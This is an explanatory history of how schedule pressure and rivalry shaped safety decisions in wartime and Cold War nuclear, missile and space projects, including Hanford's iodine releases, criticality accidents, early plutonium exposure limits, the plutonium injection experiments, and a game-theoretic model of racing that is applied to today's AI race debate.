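# Safety and risk-taking under schedule pressure in wartime and race megaprojects

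## The projects, their deadlines and the hazards they handled

Between 1942 and the late 1960s, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain ran very large state projects to build the first nuclear weapons, intercontinental missiles, nuclear submarines and spacecraft that could carry people to the Moon. Most of the work was secret, and nearly all of it had a deadline. People died in many of these projects, some from hazards that the engineers in charge had understood beforehand.

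A project is in a race when its leaders believe, rightly or wrongly, that a rival may reach the goal first and that this would be very bad. Schedule pressure exists when a deadline or output target makes it hard to carry out a safety step or ask for a delay. A race usually brings schedule pressure, but a factory with a monthly quota can have it without a rival.

The Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb, ran officially from June 1942 to August 1947 and employed more than 130,000 people, by the National Park Service's count. According to the Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project* (2010), an official history, the government's first outlay on uranium research, in February 1940, was $6,000. Two years later the country was at war, and its leaders feared that Germany, where chemists had discovered nuclear fission in 1938, was ahead. Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's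 wartime research office, told President Franklin Roosevelt in March 1942 that a bomb was possible in 1944 if everyone hurried. Roosevelt replied that the work should go forward "with due regard to time".

Leslie Groves, the Army engineer who took command that September, gave the scientists choosing a reactor design a week to decide, on the grounds that even a wrong decision was better than none. In late 1944, American investigators learned from papers they found in Strasbourg that Germany had no serious bomb programme, but the American work did not slow down.

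Seven other programmes followed under pressures of their own.

| Programme | Rival | Date or target | Who could order a delay | Accident or release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, 1942–47 | Germany | A bomb in time for use in the war; by late 1942, the first half of 1945 | Groves; above him a military committee and the president | Iodine releases at Hanford, 1944–47; deaths in hand-run experiments at Los Alamos, 1945 and 1946 |
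| Soviet bomb project, from 1945 | United States | A first bomb by the start of 1948; the test came in August 1949 | Lavrentiy Beria, the security chief who ran the project; Stalin | Waste-tank explosion at Mayak, 1957 |
| British plutonium and hydrogen-bomb work, 1947–58 | Soviet Union, with a wish to keep up with the United States | A first test in 1952; a hydrogen bomb before an expected ban on testing | The prime minister and senior ministers; from 1954 also the Atomic Energy Authority | Windscale reactor fire, 1957 |
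| US thermonuclear testing, from 1950 | Soviet Union | A usable hydrogen bomb as soon as possible, through scheduled Pacific test series | The task force commander for a single shot; the Atomic Energy Commission and the president for a series | Castle Bravo fallout, 1954 |
| Soviet missiles (the R-16) | United States | A first launch before the 7 November 1960 anniversary of the Revolution | Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, who chaired the launch commission; Nikita Khrushchev | Launch-pad explosion, October 1960 |
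| Soviet crewed spaceflight (Soyuz) | United States | A flight in spring 1967, close to May Day | The state commission for the flight; the party leadership | Soyuz 1 crash, 1967 |
| Soviet nuclear submarines, from 1952 | United States Navy | Delivery dates in the state plan | The navy and the shipbuilding ministry; the party leadership | Reactor accident on the K-19, 1961 |
| Apollo, from 1961 | Soviet Union | A landing before the end of the decade | NASA's administrator and programme managers | Apollo 1 fire, 1967 |

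In most of these programmes, the official who could postpone a step would also have to answer for being late. The deadlines varied widely. Apollo's managers had more than eight years and a large budget to spread risk over, while Nedelin's launch crew was working towards a holiday two weeks away.

### From uranium to plutonium

The bomb programmes needed fissile material, such as uranium-235 or plutonium-239, which can sustain a nuclear chain reaction. Uranium-235 makes up less than one per cent of natural uranium, and separating it from the more common uranium-238 is slow and expensive because the two react chemically in the same way. Plutonium hardly exists in nature, but a reactor can make it from uranium-238, and chemists can then extract it because it is a different element. The United States made plutonium this way at Hanford in Washington State, the Soviet Union at Mayak in the southern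 Urals and Britain at Windscale on the Cumbrian coast.

To make plutonium, Hanford's workers first irradiated uranium. They sealed short uranium rods, called slugs, in aluminium cans and loaded them into 2,004 tubes that ran through a 1,200-ton block of graphite. When an atom of uranium-235 splits, it releases neutrons, and the graphite slows them, making them more likely to split other uranium-235 atoms. Uranium-238 absorbs some of the neutrons and becomes uranium-239, which decays into neptunium-239 and then into plutonium-239, as the Department of Energy's *Reactor Operations* explains. Workers irradiated about 4,000 pounds of uranium for each pound of plutonium, according to the National Park Service's *Manhattan Project Science at Hanford*.

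Five feet of shielding protected the reactor crews, but people nearby were exposed through the Columbia River. Hanford's first eight reactors pumped river water past the fuel slugs once and then returned it to the river. *The Plutonium Production Story at the Hanford Site* (Gerber, 1996) reports that nearly 14,000 curies of radioactivity a day reached the river by 1960, and that some of it built up in fish to levels far above those in the water. The cans around the slugs could also split inside the reactor and contaminate the water directly. This happened 115 times in 1951, after managers had begun running the reactors above their design power.

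Every four to six weeks workers pushed a tenth to a fifth of the slugs out of the back of the reactor into a deep basin, where water carried off the heat and blocked the radiation. The cooling time is how long irradiated fuel is left to decay before workers dissolve it. Longer cooling costs little money but delays the delivery of plutonium to bomb designers. Short cooling exposes the workers who handle the fuel next to more radiation, but it has a larger effect on people downwind.

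In the third step, Hanford dissolved the uranium slugs in long, windowless concrete buildings that workers called canyons. Operators controlled everything from behind a wall seven feet thick, because nobody could approach the equipment once it had started. They stripped off the aluminium with boiling sodium hydroxide and dissolved the uranium in nitric acid. This freed gases trapped in the metal, which left through the stack. Among them was iodine-131, a fission product with a half-life of about eight days that collects in the thyroid, often after people drink milk from cows that have grazed on contaminated grass. The National Research Council, reviewing a study of Hanford's releases, reported that iodine-131 accounted for over 90 per cent of the radiation dose the public had received from the site.

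The next stage is chemical separation, and Hanford's first process relied on the fact that plutonium in one chemical state settles out of solution with solid bismuth phosphate, while in another it stays in the liquid. Operators switched the plutonium back and forth between the two states, separated the solid in a centrifuge each time and discarded whichever part lacked the plutonium. This cut the gamma radiation by a factor of about 100,000, and the product left for Los Alamos as a wet paste, in cans holding about a kilogram each. The danger at this stage is to the workers, who may inhale plutonium or collect too much of it in one vessel.

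Nearly everything except the plutonium is waste, including the uranium, the acids and almost all the fission products. The most radioactive liquid went into underground tanks and the rest into the soil, according to the State of Oregon's *Hanford Tank Waste*. Managers put off deciding what to do with the waste until after the war. Such waste keeps giving off heat in storage, so a neglected tank can become dangerous years after the plant has delivered its plutonium.

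### Criticality

A nuclear chain reaction depends on *k*, the average number of neutrons from each fission that cause another fission. The reaction dies out if *k* is below 1, holds steady if *k* is exactly 1 (the "critical" state), and grows if *k* is above 1. A reactor is designed to run at *k* = 1. A criticality accident is an unintended chain reaction that releases a burst of radiation. It usually doesn't cause an explosion, because the heat expands the material or fills it with bubbles, which stops the reaction.

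The amount of fissile material needed for a chain reaction depends on how easily neutrons escape, and a sphere loses the fewest. In 1958 plutonium went critical in a tank at Los Alamos, in a layer only a fifth as deep as it was broad. McLaughlin, Monahan and colleagues (2000), in *A Review of Criticality Accidents*, put the amount at 2.94 kilograms and estimated that 0.84 kilograms would have been enough in a spherical vessel. Water also lowers the threshold because its hydrogen slows the neutrons. For solid plutonium metal, their comparable estimate, from a Siberian accident, was about nine kilograms. A reflector, called a tamper at wartime Los Alamos, is material around a core that reduces the amount needed by sending neutrons back into it. A worker's hands also reflect neutrons because they are mostly water.

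An operator can therefore cause an accident without adding any plutonium, by pouring an amount that was safe in a narrow bottle into a wide drum. Of the 60 accidents that McLaughlin and colleagues describe, 22 happened in processing plants. Those 22 killed nine people, and all but one involved solutions or slurries. The radiation is deadly within a few metres but weakens quickly with distance, so the victims were workers. Only one of the 22 left measurable contamination outside the plant boundary.

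### Radioactivity and dose

The half-life of a radioactive substance is the time in which half of it decays. After a time *t*, the fraction left is (1/2) raised to the power *t*/*T*, where *T* is the half-life. For iodine-131, which has a half-life of 8.04 days, about 65 per cent remains after five days of cooling, 1.3 per cent after 50 days, 0.04 per cent after 90 days and less than one part in five million after six months.

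Sources disagree about how long Hanford let its irradiated fuel cool before processing it. The National Park Service gives two to three months, Gerber a few weeks to perhaps 50 days for the earliest period, and the National Research Council only a few days in the first years. The Council's figure fits best with the 685,000 curies of iodine-131 that it reports were released from 1944 to 1947, because hardly any would have been left after two or three months. All three figures may describe some part of the plant's practice, but the Park Service's cannot have been the usual cooling time during those releases.

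Curies and becquerels measure the amount of radioactivity. One becquerel is one decay a second and one curie is 37 billion, so 685,000 curies is about 25 million billion becquerels. These units do not measure how badly a person has been hurt, which also depends on distance, shielding and whether the material has got inside the body.

One gray, or 100 rad, is a dose of one joule of radiation energy per kilogram of tissue. The sievert, equal to 100 rem, adjusts this for the kind of radiation, so one gray of gamma rays is one sievert and one gray of the alpha particles that plutonium gives off is 20. Natural sources give the average person about 3.0 millisieverts (thousandths of a sievert) a year, according to ARPANSA's *Australian experts contribute to global radiation report* (2026), which relays a new United Nations estimate. Better data and methods raised the estimate from 2.4, a figure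 that is still common. A dose of 4 to 5 sieverts received over a very short period kills about half of those exposed within 30 days, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Lethal dose (LD)*. That is well over a thousand years of natural background radiation. The same dose spread over a lifetime would not cause acute radiation sickness, but it would raise the risk of cancer.

### When did urgency change a decision?

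New and dangerous technology fails in unhurried projects too, so an accident in a hurried project does not show that hurry caused it. The narrower question for all eight programmes is when urgency or secrecy changed a safety decision, and how one could tell.

The most direct evidence that schedule pressure led to risk-taking is a record of a skipped step and the reason for it. The Manhattan Project's managers took three untried methods of making fissile material straight to full-scale construction, without the pilot plants that engineers normally use to find problems. The Department of Energy's historians attribute this to the need for haste and describe it as "violating all manufacturing practices". The case is not clear-cut, though, because DuPont, the chemical company that built Hanford, did build a trial reactor and a pilot separation plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and staff who had worked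 there moved on to Hanford.

Despite the hurry, other decisions from the same months were cautious. In November 1942 Groves learned that the Chicago physicists were building the first reactor under a stadium in the middle of the city, and he and a committee of scientists spent several days satisfying themselves that it posed little danger. Planners put the production reactors at remote Hanford partly because Oak Ridge was too close to Knoxville, and they wanted nothing within four miles of the separation plants.

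Timing is also evidence. If a precaution lapses under pressure and returns when the pressure lifts, pressure is a good explanation, provided nobody learned anything important in between. Criticality accidents show how hard that condition is to meet. McLaughlin and colleagues found none in processing plants for about the first decade, then roughly one a year in both the Soviet Union and the United States around 1960, then about one every ten years from the later 1960s. Most happened in the peak years of Cold War production, but by then the plants were also handling far more fissile material with few specialists to advise them, so accidents would probably have risen without any deadline.

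The Soviet plants' equipment is better evidence. Until their first criticality accident, in 1953, nearly all their process vessels had shapes in which a solution could go critical. The plants had chosen these shapes to maximise production. By 1968 they had replaced more than 95 per cent of these vessels with safer ones.

Secrecy makes all of this harder to establish. Many Manhattan Project workers learned what they had been working on from the radio after Hiroshima, and were in no position to object to a hazard beforehand. Documents on specific radioactive releases from Hanford became public in 1986. McLaughlin and colleagues had almost no published record of the Soviet accidents, so they pieced the events together from original notes and late-night telephone calls to people who knew about them.

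## Why competing projects accept more risk

A project's leaders can think a precaution worthwhile and still skip it, because they expect a rival to skip it too. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) presented a small mathematical model of this in *Racing to the Precipice*. They designed it for races to build artificial intelligence, but noted that it could also describe other technology races in which finishing first brings a large advantage.

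### The model

Several teams compete to build a powerful technology. Each has a capability, *c*, which represents its talent, money and equipment and is drawn at random, with equal probability, from 0 to a maximum, *µ*. Each team then chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins.

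After that, only the winner's safety matters. The technology works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster that ruins everyone. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to every team. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At an enmity of 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) explain in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* that an enmity of 0.4 means a team regards a rival's victory as 40 per cent as bad as a disaster.

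The maximum capability, *µ*, determines how much a team can gain by skipping precautions. Dropping all of them adds one point to its score. This rarely changes who wins if capabilities range up to 10, but it can put the weakest team ahead of the strongest if they range only up to 1.

Armstrong and colleagues then looked for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own.

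### An example with two teams

Suppose team A has a capability of 0.9, team B has 0.7, their enmity is 0.5, and each knows the other's capability. If both choose complete safety, A wins and nothing goes wrong. A's payoff is 1 and B's is 0.5.

But B can do better by cutting its safety to just under 0.8, which puts it ahead of A and gives it nearly a 0.8 chance of a success worth 1. A then has to cut its own safety to get back in front, and B cuts again. This stops when A's safety has fallen to 0.4. B would then have to go below 0.2 to win, and a chance of success that low is worth less to B than losing to A, which is worth 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. If A raised its safety again, B would win with its safety at 0.2.

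So A still wins, but now with a 60 per cent chance of disaster. A's expected payoff drops from 1 to 0.4 and B's from 0.5 to 0.2. In general, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.5, A could have been completely safe. With the same lead of 0.2 but an enmity of 1, its safety would have been 0.2 and the risk 80 per cent.

When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, a team that cuts safety by a small amount *x* raises its chance of winning by *x*/*µ*, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more than losing. But with *n* teams, there is a 1/*n* chance that the team would have won anyway, and then the cut adds *x* to the chance of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = *µ*/(*en*). If that value is more than 1, the teams choose complete safety.

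The formulas in the paper give the following chances of disaster when *µ* is 1, averaged over all the capabilities the teams might have.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More enmity raises the risk in every case, and at this value of *µ*, so do more teams. Knowledge also adds risk, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. A team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to gamble that an ignorant team lacks. However, adding teams sometimes lowers the risk. If *µ* is 5, enmity is 0.5 and each team knows only its own capability, the risk is 3 per cent with two teams and about 1 per cent with five, because only weak teams gamble and a weak team is unlikely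 to win in a large field.

These results depend heavily on the model's assumptions. In the model, safety measures always slow a team down, whereas a pilot plant that finds a fault early can save time. The teams choose once and cannot make agreements. A disaster also hurts every team equally, which eventually stops B from cutting safety further. The wartime plants lacked this limit. Iodine from Hanford's stacks harmed neighbours who had no say in the schedule, while the plant kept delivering plutonium. For hazards of that kind, the model probably understates how much risk a hurried project will accept.

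Changing the assumptions can also make the race safer. Bova and colleagues had the teams promise in advance to give away part of the winnings, which makes losing less painful. If A and B each pledged half to causes they regarded as only 20 per cent as bad as a disaster, their effective enmity would fall from 0.5 to about 0.28, and A's safety would rise from 0.4 to 0.72.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that keep adjusting their speed instead of choosing it once, with the danger depending on how far the leader is ahead of safety research. The firms can hold back together more easily when the danger is greater or when they are more patient. But both may still race even when safety research moves almost as fast as development can. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) adds, from earlier work on games of this kind, that such restraint is harder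 to sustain when capabilities are hidden. That is some reason to doubt that ignorance of capabilities is safest once teams can respond to one another.

Beliefs about a rival matter even more in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), where players choose between safe and unsafe development. With its payoffs, two players who must each choose to play always safe or always unsafe will both play unsafe if the chance that unsafe play causes disaster is below about 52 per cent. Above about 92 per cent, both play safe. In between, each does best by copying the other, so a player who wrongly expects a rival to race can start the race.

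### Germany and the Alsos mission

Armstrong and colleagues' model assumes that every team knows whether it has a rival. A team without a rival gains nothing by cutting safety, so a team that wrongly believes it has one takes the risk without any benefit. Something close to this happened in the Manhattan Project.

Enmity toward Germany was about as strong as it could be. According to *"Always" the target?* (Makhijani, 1995), the overriding reason the refugee physicists central to the Manhattan Project joined was fear that Hitler would get the bomb first. In August 1943, the committee supervising the project warned that, in a long war, Germany might have a usable bomb before the United States did.

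Germany decided against a full-scale effort to build an atomic bomb in 1942, because its officials and physicists expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and the arms industry needed the labour and materials. Research continued but never became an industrial programme, according to the Nuclear Museum's *The Race for the Bomb*.

Groves sent a team of soldiers and scientists, code-named Alsos, behind the advancing Allied armies to find out how far the Germans had progressed. The team reached Strasbourg on 25 November 1944 and found several German physicists hiding in the hospital, dressed as medical staff (Houghton 2013, *The Principal Uncertainty*). The physicists would not talk, but they and their colleagues had left behind letters and notes full of casual talk about their work. These showed that Germany had not separated uranium-235 in any useful amount and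 that, as late as August, it was still in the early stages of building a reactor. The Americans had achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction almost two years earlier. Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's chief scientist, judged that the Germans were about where the Americans had been in 1940.

The news made one part of the war less hurried, though the bomb project itself did not slow down. General Walter Bedell Smith, Eisenhower's chief of staff, asked Vannevar Bush whether the army should speed up its attack and accept heavier casualties to finish before Germany had a bomb. Bush told him that Eisenhower could take another couple of years if he needed them. This fits the model, in which a leader with a large enough lead can be careful.

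### Why the work went on

This is partly because Germany had never been the only target. In May 1943 the same supervising committee discussed where to use the first bomb, and the general view was that it should be used on a Japanese fleet at Truk, in the Pacific. The scientists did not know this. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, told Makhijani half a century later that he was amazed to hear it.

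Makhijani also argues that the project had built up a momentum of its own. Officials had secretly spent a great deal of money and would have to account for it. In March 1945 James Byrnes, who ran the Office of War Mobilization, warned Roosevelt that a failure would bring "relentless investigation and criticism". The Soviet Union was also replacing Germany as the rival. The government enlarged the Alsos mission after Strasbourg and, by Houghton's account, gave it the job of keeping German uranium and scientists out of Soviet hands.

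Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, had joined the work to deter a German bomb. When he learned late in 1944 that there would not be one, he asked to go home, and he sailed on Christmas Eve. According to a 2005 account in The New York Review of Books, based on e-mails with Rotblat, security officials threatened to arrest him if he told his colleagues why he was leaving.

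Rotblat's motives may have been more complicated. Wellerstein (2012), in *The "Doubts" of General Groves (1946)*, reports biographer Andrew Brown's argument that the project also pushed Rotblat out. He had kept his Polish citizenship, and the head of the British team had diplomatic reasons for wanting to remove non-British members. Even so, Rotblat seems to have been the only scientist who left because the German threat had gone.

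In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from his 1985 essay, Rotblat gave several reasons why others stayed on the atomic bomb project. The most common was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Some feared for their careers. Others accepted the argument that a quick end to the war with Japan would save many American lives.

The best argument for haste is that ending a war sooner saves lives, which is true even without a rival. Suppose that a war kills 1,000 people a day and that a precaution would delay the bomb by ten days. If the bomb would end the war as soon as it was ready, the precaution would lead to 10,000 more deaths, far more than a plant accident was likely to cause. But this calculation assumes that the precaution delays the whole project, not just one workshop, and that the bomb ends the war. It also leaves out the people the bomb kills. If there were an even chance that the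 precaution delayed the bomb and an even chance that the bomb ended the war, the expected loss from the precaution would fall to 2,500 lives, before subtracting those the bomb killed. The argument no longer applied after August 1945, when any further hurry needed another justification. Haste can also kill people, as Bedell Smith's question to Bush suggests.

### The missile gap

The United States made a similar mistake about the Soviet Union in the late 1950s. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in October 1957, an expert panel warned President Eisenhower that the country was falling behind in long-range missiles. Air Force and CIA analysts expected several hundred Soviet missiles, perhaps as early as 1959. Daniel Ellsberg, who studied the problem at RAND, a research institute that advised the Air Force, later recalled working 70-hour weeks in his first summer there.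 He and another young analyst declined to join the pension scheme because neither believed he would live to collect it.

The missile gap that the United States had hurried to close did not exist. By 1961 American intelligence could find very few Soviet missiles. Ellsberg put the number at four, against about forty American ones. Khrushchev had been bluffing when he boasted that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. The United States did not slow down when it learned that it was ahead.

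### What leaders could have known

The usual defence of the people who hurried is that they could not have known the state of Germany's nuclear programme. Preston (2017) argues that the Allies had only fragments of intelligence about Germany and reasonably feared the worst. The fragments were alarming. According to HistoryNet, German scientists had started work on uranium two years before the Americans and had quickly rebuilt a damaged Norwegian plant that made heavy water, which they needed for a reactor. In September 1944 the Alsos team learned that a Belgian mining company had sent Germany more than 1,000 tons of refined uranium during the occupation.

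*The Bomb That Wasn't Needed* (Military History Now, 2018) reports that British intelligence knew by the summer of 1942 that the plant's heavy water was going to only two addresses, at least one of them purely academic, and did not tell the Americans. The deliveries suggested only a small reactor programme, but they could not rule out a bomb made from uranium-235, which does not require heavy water.

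On the evidence available in 1942, even a modest chance that Hitler alone would have a bomb justified a very fast American programme. That justification no longer applied after late 1944, when documents found at Strasbourg gave the Americans good evidence that Germany was not close to a bomb, and Groves himself accepted it.

The Soviet project had a real rival, and after August 1945 Stalin knew that the United States had the bomb. The Americans, who had overestimated the German project, underestimated the Soviet one. They let their atomic intelligence organisation fall apart after the war, and the consensus was that the Soviet Union could not have a bomb before 1953. It tested one in August 1949. Houghton blames estimates that relied on what the Americans and Germans had achieved, with very little information from the Soviet Union itself.

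### The debate in 2025 and 2026

Many American politicians and executives say that the country is in an AI race with China. Supporters of racing reason that each side is better off speeding up, no matter what the other does. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects this reasoning for artificial general intelligence, or AI that can match people at most mental work. It argues that the prize is probably smaller than racers think and that racing makes an opponent more likely to race. If so, the two sides are in the middle range of the 2026 experiment, where each does best by copying the other.

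Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, go further and argue that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. Two of them also wrote *Against racing to AGI*, so the papers are not independent judgements. Their assessment could soon be out of date, as the American estimate of the Soviet bomb was.

In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) thinks it is essential to stop authoritarian states from using powerful AI to dominate the world. But she also wants any government AI project to have a specialised body that tracks its rivals' actual progress, and to keep the option of leaving the race if it finds that it cannot build the technology safely.

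## Setting exposure limits while production was already running

When the Manhattan Project began, nobody knew how much plutonium a person could safely absorb, because scientists had made only specks of it. The project's leaders, hurrying to beat Germany, built factories and started production while the medical research was still under way, so doctors had to set limits for people who were already handling the material.

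This work created health physics, the profession of measuring radiation and protecting people from it. In July 1942 the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, which was designing the first reactors, set up a health division under Robert Stone, a radiologist who had treated cancer patients with Berkeley's particle accelerator. Herbert Parker, an English hospital physicist, joined Stone in Chicago, then ran radiation monitoring at Oak Ridge and, from 1944, at Hanford. He also devised the rem, a unit of radiation dose.

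Louis Hempelmann, a doctor who had studied with Stone at Berkeley, took charge of health at Los Alamos in March 1943. A planner told him to expect fifty or sixty men at risk, from hazards no greater than those around an accelerator. Two months later a committee assigned Los Alamos to purify plutonium and turn it into metal. The chemistry and metallurgy staff grew from about 20 in June 1943 to about 400 by 1945, according to *The Human Plutonium Injection Experiments*, a history by Moss and Eckhardt that Los Alamos published in 1995.

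### Limits from X-rays and radium

A tolerance dose was the exposure that experts thought would do a worker no lasting harm. Such limits were nearly ten years old when Oak Ridge's reactor started up, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's history, *75 years of science and technology*. The X-ray limit was based on the exposure of hospital technicians. In the 1920s the physicist Arthur Mutscheller estimated that technicians in well-run clinics, who seemed healthy, received about a hundredth of a skin-reddening dose each month, or roughly 0.2 roentgens a day. In 1934 an American committee chose a limit of 0.1 roentgens a day, and the Manhattan Project kept it. A roentgen of X-rays is close to one rem, so this limit allows about 30 rem over 300 working days, six times the current American annual limit.

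For radioactive material inside the body, the best evidence came from women who had painted luminous watch dials. They swallowed radium when they licked their brushes to a point. It settled in their bones, and many developed bone disease or cancer. As little as one or two micrograms (millionths of a gram) could be fatal. Shortly before the war, at the Navy's request, a committee set the limit for radium in the body at 0.1 micrograms. Its chairman, Robley Evans, described this as a level at which "we would feel comfortable if our own wife or daughter were the subject".

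Stone's group derived a plutonium limit from the radium limit of 0.1 microgram. Both metals give off alpha particles, which cannot get through skin but badly damage tissue they touch. A microgram of plutonium-239 gives off about a sixteenth as many as a microgram of radium. Radium also turns into other elements that release alpha particles, so the group estimated that it was about 50 times as harmful as plutonium, microgram for microgram. Multiplying the radium limit by 50 gave 5 micrograms, which the project adopted as the plutonium limit in January 1944.

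Arthur Compton, who directed the plutonium research, thought that the factor of 50 was probably the worst case, but animal experiments soon cast doubt on this. The project had given Joseph Hamilton, a Berkeley doctor, 11 milligrams of plutonium for tests on rats, about 2 per cent of everything the Oak Ridge reactor had produced. Hamilton and a group in Chicago found that radium becomes buried in the bone mineral, while plutonium stays on the bone's growing surfaces, close to the blood-forming marrow. Up to 30 per cent of the plutonium went to the liver at first. After three weeks, the animals were excreting plutonium about ten times more slowly than radium.

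In May 1945 Wright Langham, a biochemist in Hempelmann's group, supported a lower operating limit of 1 microgram in place of a more formal policy. In a letter quoted by the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments, which President Clinton appointed in 1994, Langham wrote that with this limit "the medico-legal aspect will have been taken care of" and, more importantly, the laboratory would run only a small risk of poisoning someone if plutonium proved unusually toxic. The lower limit was a precaution, since nobody had yet seen a person harmed by plutonium.

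### Badges, nose swabs and urine

Chicago's physicists developed the film badge, photographic film that workers wore on their clothes and that darkened when beta or gamma rays struck it. It suited the reactors at Oak Ridge and Hanford. But a badge shows a dose only after the worker has received it, so it could not have saved Harry Daghlian and Louis Slotin, the Los Alamos physicists who died after experiments they ran by hand in 1945 and 1946. It also could not detect plutonium in a worker's lungs, because alpha particles do not travel far enough to reach the film.

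To check workers for plutonium, monitors at Los Alamos wiped their nostrils with damp filter paper at the end of each day and put the paper in an alpha counter. If the count was above 50 a minute, they asked the worker what he had been doing. They wiped benches and floors in the same way. Hempelmann, Richmond and Voelz (1973), in *A Twenty-Seven Year Study of Selected Los Alamos Plutonium Workers*, report a wipe of 2.5 million counts from one room in March 1944. That meant about 35 micrograms of plutonium on a patch roughly six inches square, seven times the amount the project then allowed in a worker's whole body. Sensitive portable counters brought the monitoring under control only in June 1945.

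A nose swab could show that a worker had probably inhaled plutonium, but only his urine could show how much had stayed in his body. In the animals, daily excretion in urine had levelled off at about 0.01 per cent of their plutonium. If people did the same, someone carrying 1 microgram would pass a ten-thousandth of a microgram a day, which would produce about seven counts a minute in the counter, against a background of one. To detect so little, chemists boiled down a full day's urine, destroyed the organic matter with acid and extracted the plutonium.

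The first urine tests were alarming, with hundreds of counts a minute from some men. Much of this came from plutonium that had fallen into the flask from their hands or clothes. Hempelmann's staff began keeping workers away from the laboratory for 48 hours, then admitting them to a hospital ward where they showered and wore white cotton gloves to urinate. In a trial, samples that workers collected at home averaged 20 counts a minute, and those from the ward averaged 2.2.

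### Spring 1945 in D Building

Los Alamos handled its plutonium in the wooden D Building, which released most of its exhaust air outdoors unfiltered. The most dangerous job was recovering plutonium from spills, scraps, used crucibles and sweepings. The material varied so much that the chemists could not do this work in sealed boxes. In one step they stirred hydrogen peroxide into concentrated plutonium solution in an open hood, and the mixture fizzed and threw droplets into the room. At the busiest times they worked twelve-hour shifts, seven days a week.

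Kilogram quantities of plutonium began arriving from Hanford in April 1945. In its report for May, the chemistry division described the health situation in the recovery laboratories as much worse and still critical, but the laboratories stayed open because "shutdown of recovery will essentially shut down purification". Managers ordered better respirators, new hoods and more ventilation while work continued. Monitors recorded 1,980 decontaminations in June and 5,347 in August. Hempelmann and colleagues point out that about 41 people worked overtime on this monitoring, so the laboratory was hardly careless, but they write that the pressure to build the bomb meant work had to continue with unsatisfactory measures.

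That summer the laboratory took 14 men off recovery because their urine tests suggested they were near or over 1 microgram. The highest estimate was 1.2 micrograms, so the original limit of 5 would have allowed all of them to stay.

### What happened to the workers

Langham and Hempelmann kept track of the most heavily exposed men for the rest of their own careers. In the early 1970s doctors found nothing in the 25 survivors that they could definitely attribute to plutonium. By then, better methods had changed the estimates of how much plutonium the men carried. The highest estimate, excluding the lungs, was 0.42 microcuries, or about 6 micrograms. This was some five times the 1953 estimate for the same man.

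*Fifty years of plutonium exposure to the Manhattan Project plutonium workers* covers 26 men up to the end of 1994. Seven had died, compared with 16 expected among white American men of the same ages. But people with steady jobs tend to be healthier than the general population, so 876 unexposed Los Alamos workers are a fairer comparison. The 26 men's death rate was 0.77 times that of those workers. Eight of the 26 had had cancer, which was within the expected range, and three had died of it, one each of prostate, lung and bone cancer.

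Plutonium would be expected to cause cancer in bone, where cancer is rare. *A 42-y medical follow-up of Manhattan Project plutonium workers* reports that the plutonium level of the man with bone cancer was below the limit then in force, and a single case cannot settle whether plutonium was the cause. The group is also too small to reveal a small increase in cancer deaths. The median dose was 1.25 sieverts over the fifty years. By a common rule of thumb, each sievert adds about 5 percentage points to a person's risk of dying of cancer, so 26 men at that dose would suffer one or two extra deaths, which could not be distinguished from the cancers that would have happened anyway. The study makes a large effect, like that of radium on the dial painters, very unlikely, but it is compatible with a small one.

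### The plutonium injections

The urine test relied on the assumption that people excrete 0.01 per cent of the plutonium in their bodies each day, but nobody had measured the rate in humans. Excretion rates varied by as much as a factor of five between animal species, so the figure might have been badly wrong. In August 1944 a young chemist, Don Mastick, accidentally swallowed some plutonium solution. Hempelmann pumped his stomach, but could not tell how much was left in his body. He asked Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, for a research programme. Oppenheimer agreed, but wanted fewer than ten people on it and any human experiments done elsewhere.

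By March 1945 urine tests suggested that some workers had 1 microgram of plutonium in their bodies. Moss and Eckhardt write that there was no time for more animal experiments before the first bomb test in July. On 10 April doctors at an Army hospital in Oak Ridge injected 4.7 micrograms of plutonium into Ebb Cade, a cement worker who had broken several bones in a car accident but was otherwise in fairly good health. Within five weeks, a patient in Chicago and another in San Francisco were also injected. By July 1947 doctors had injected 18 patients, including 11 at the University of Rochester.

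None of the 18 subjects could have benefited. The researchers did not expect anyone to fall ill straight away, and apparently nobody did, but they knew that cancer might appear ten or twenty years later, so they tried to choose people who would die before then. A 1962 paper by Los Alamos scientists, quoted by the Nuclear Museum, called the subjects "terminal patients", but several were not terminally ill. The San Francisco patient had a stomach ulcer that his doctors had mistaken for cancer, and he lived for almost 21 more years before dying of heart disease.

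The experiment did help protect workers. Cade's plutonium excretion levelled off at about 0.02 per cent a day, twice the animal rate, which implied that the early tests had overstated how much plutonium workers carried. Langham used the results and data from workers to build a formula for estimating the plutonium in a person's body, and laboratories have used versions of it since 1950.

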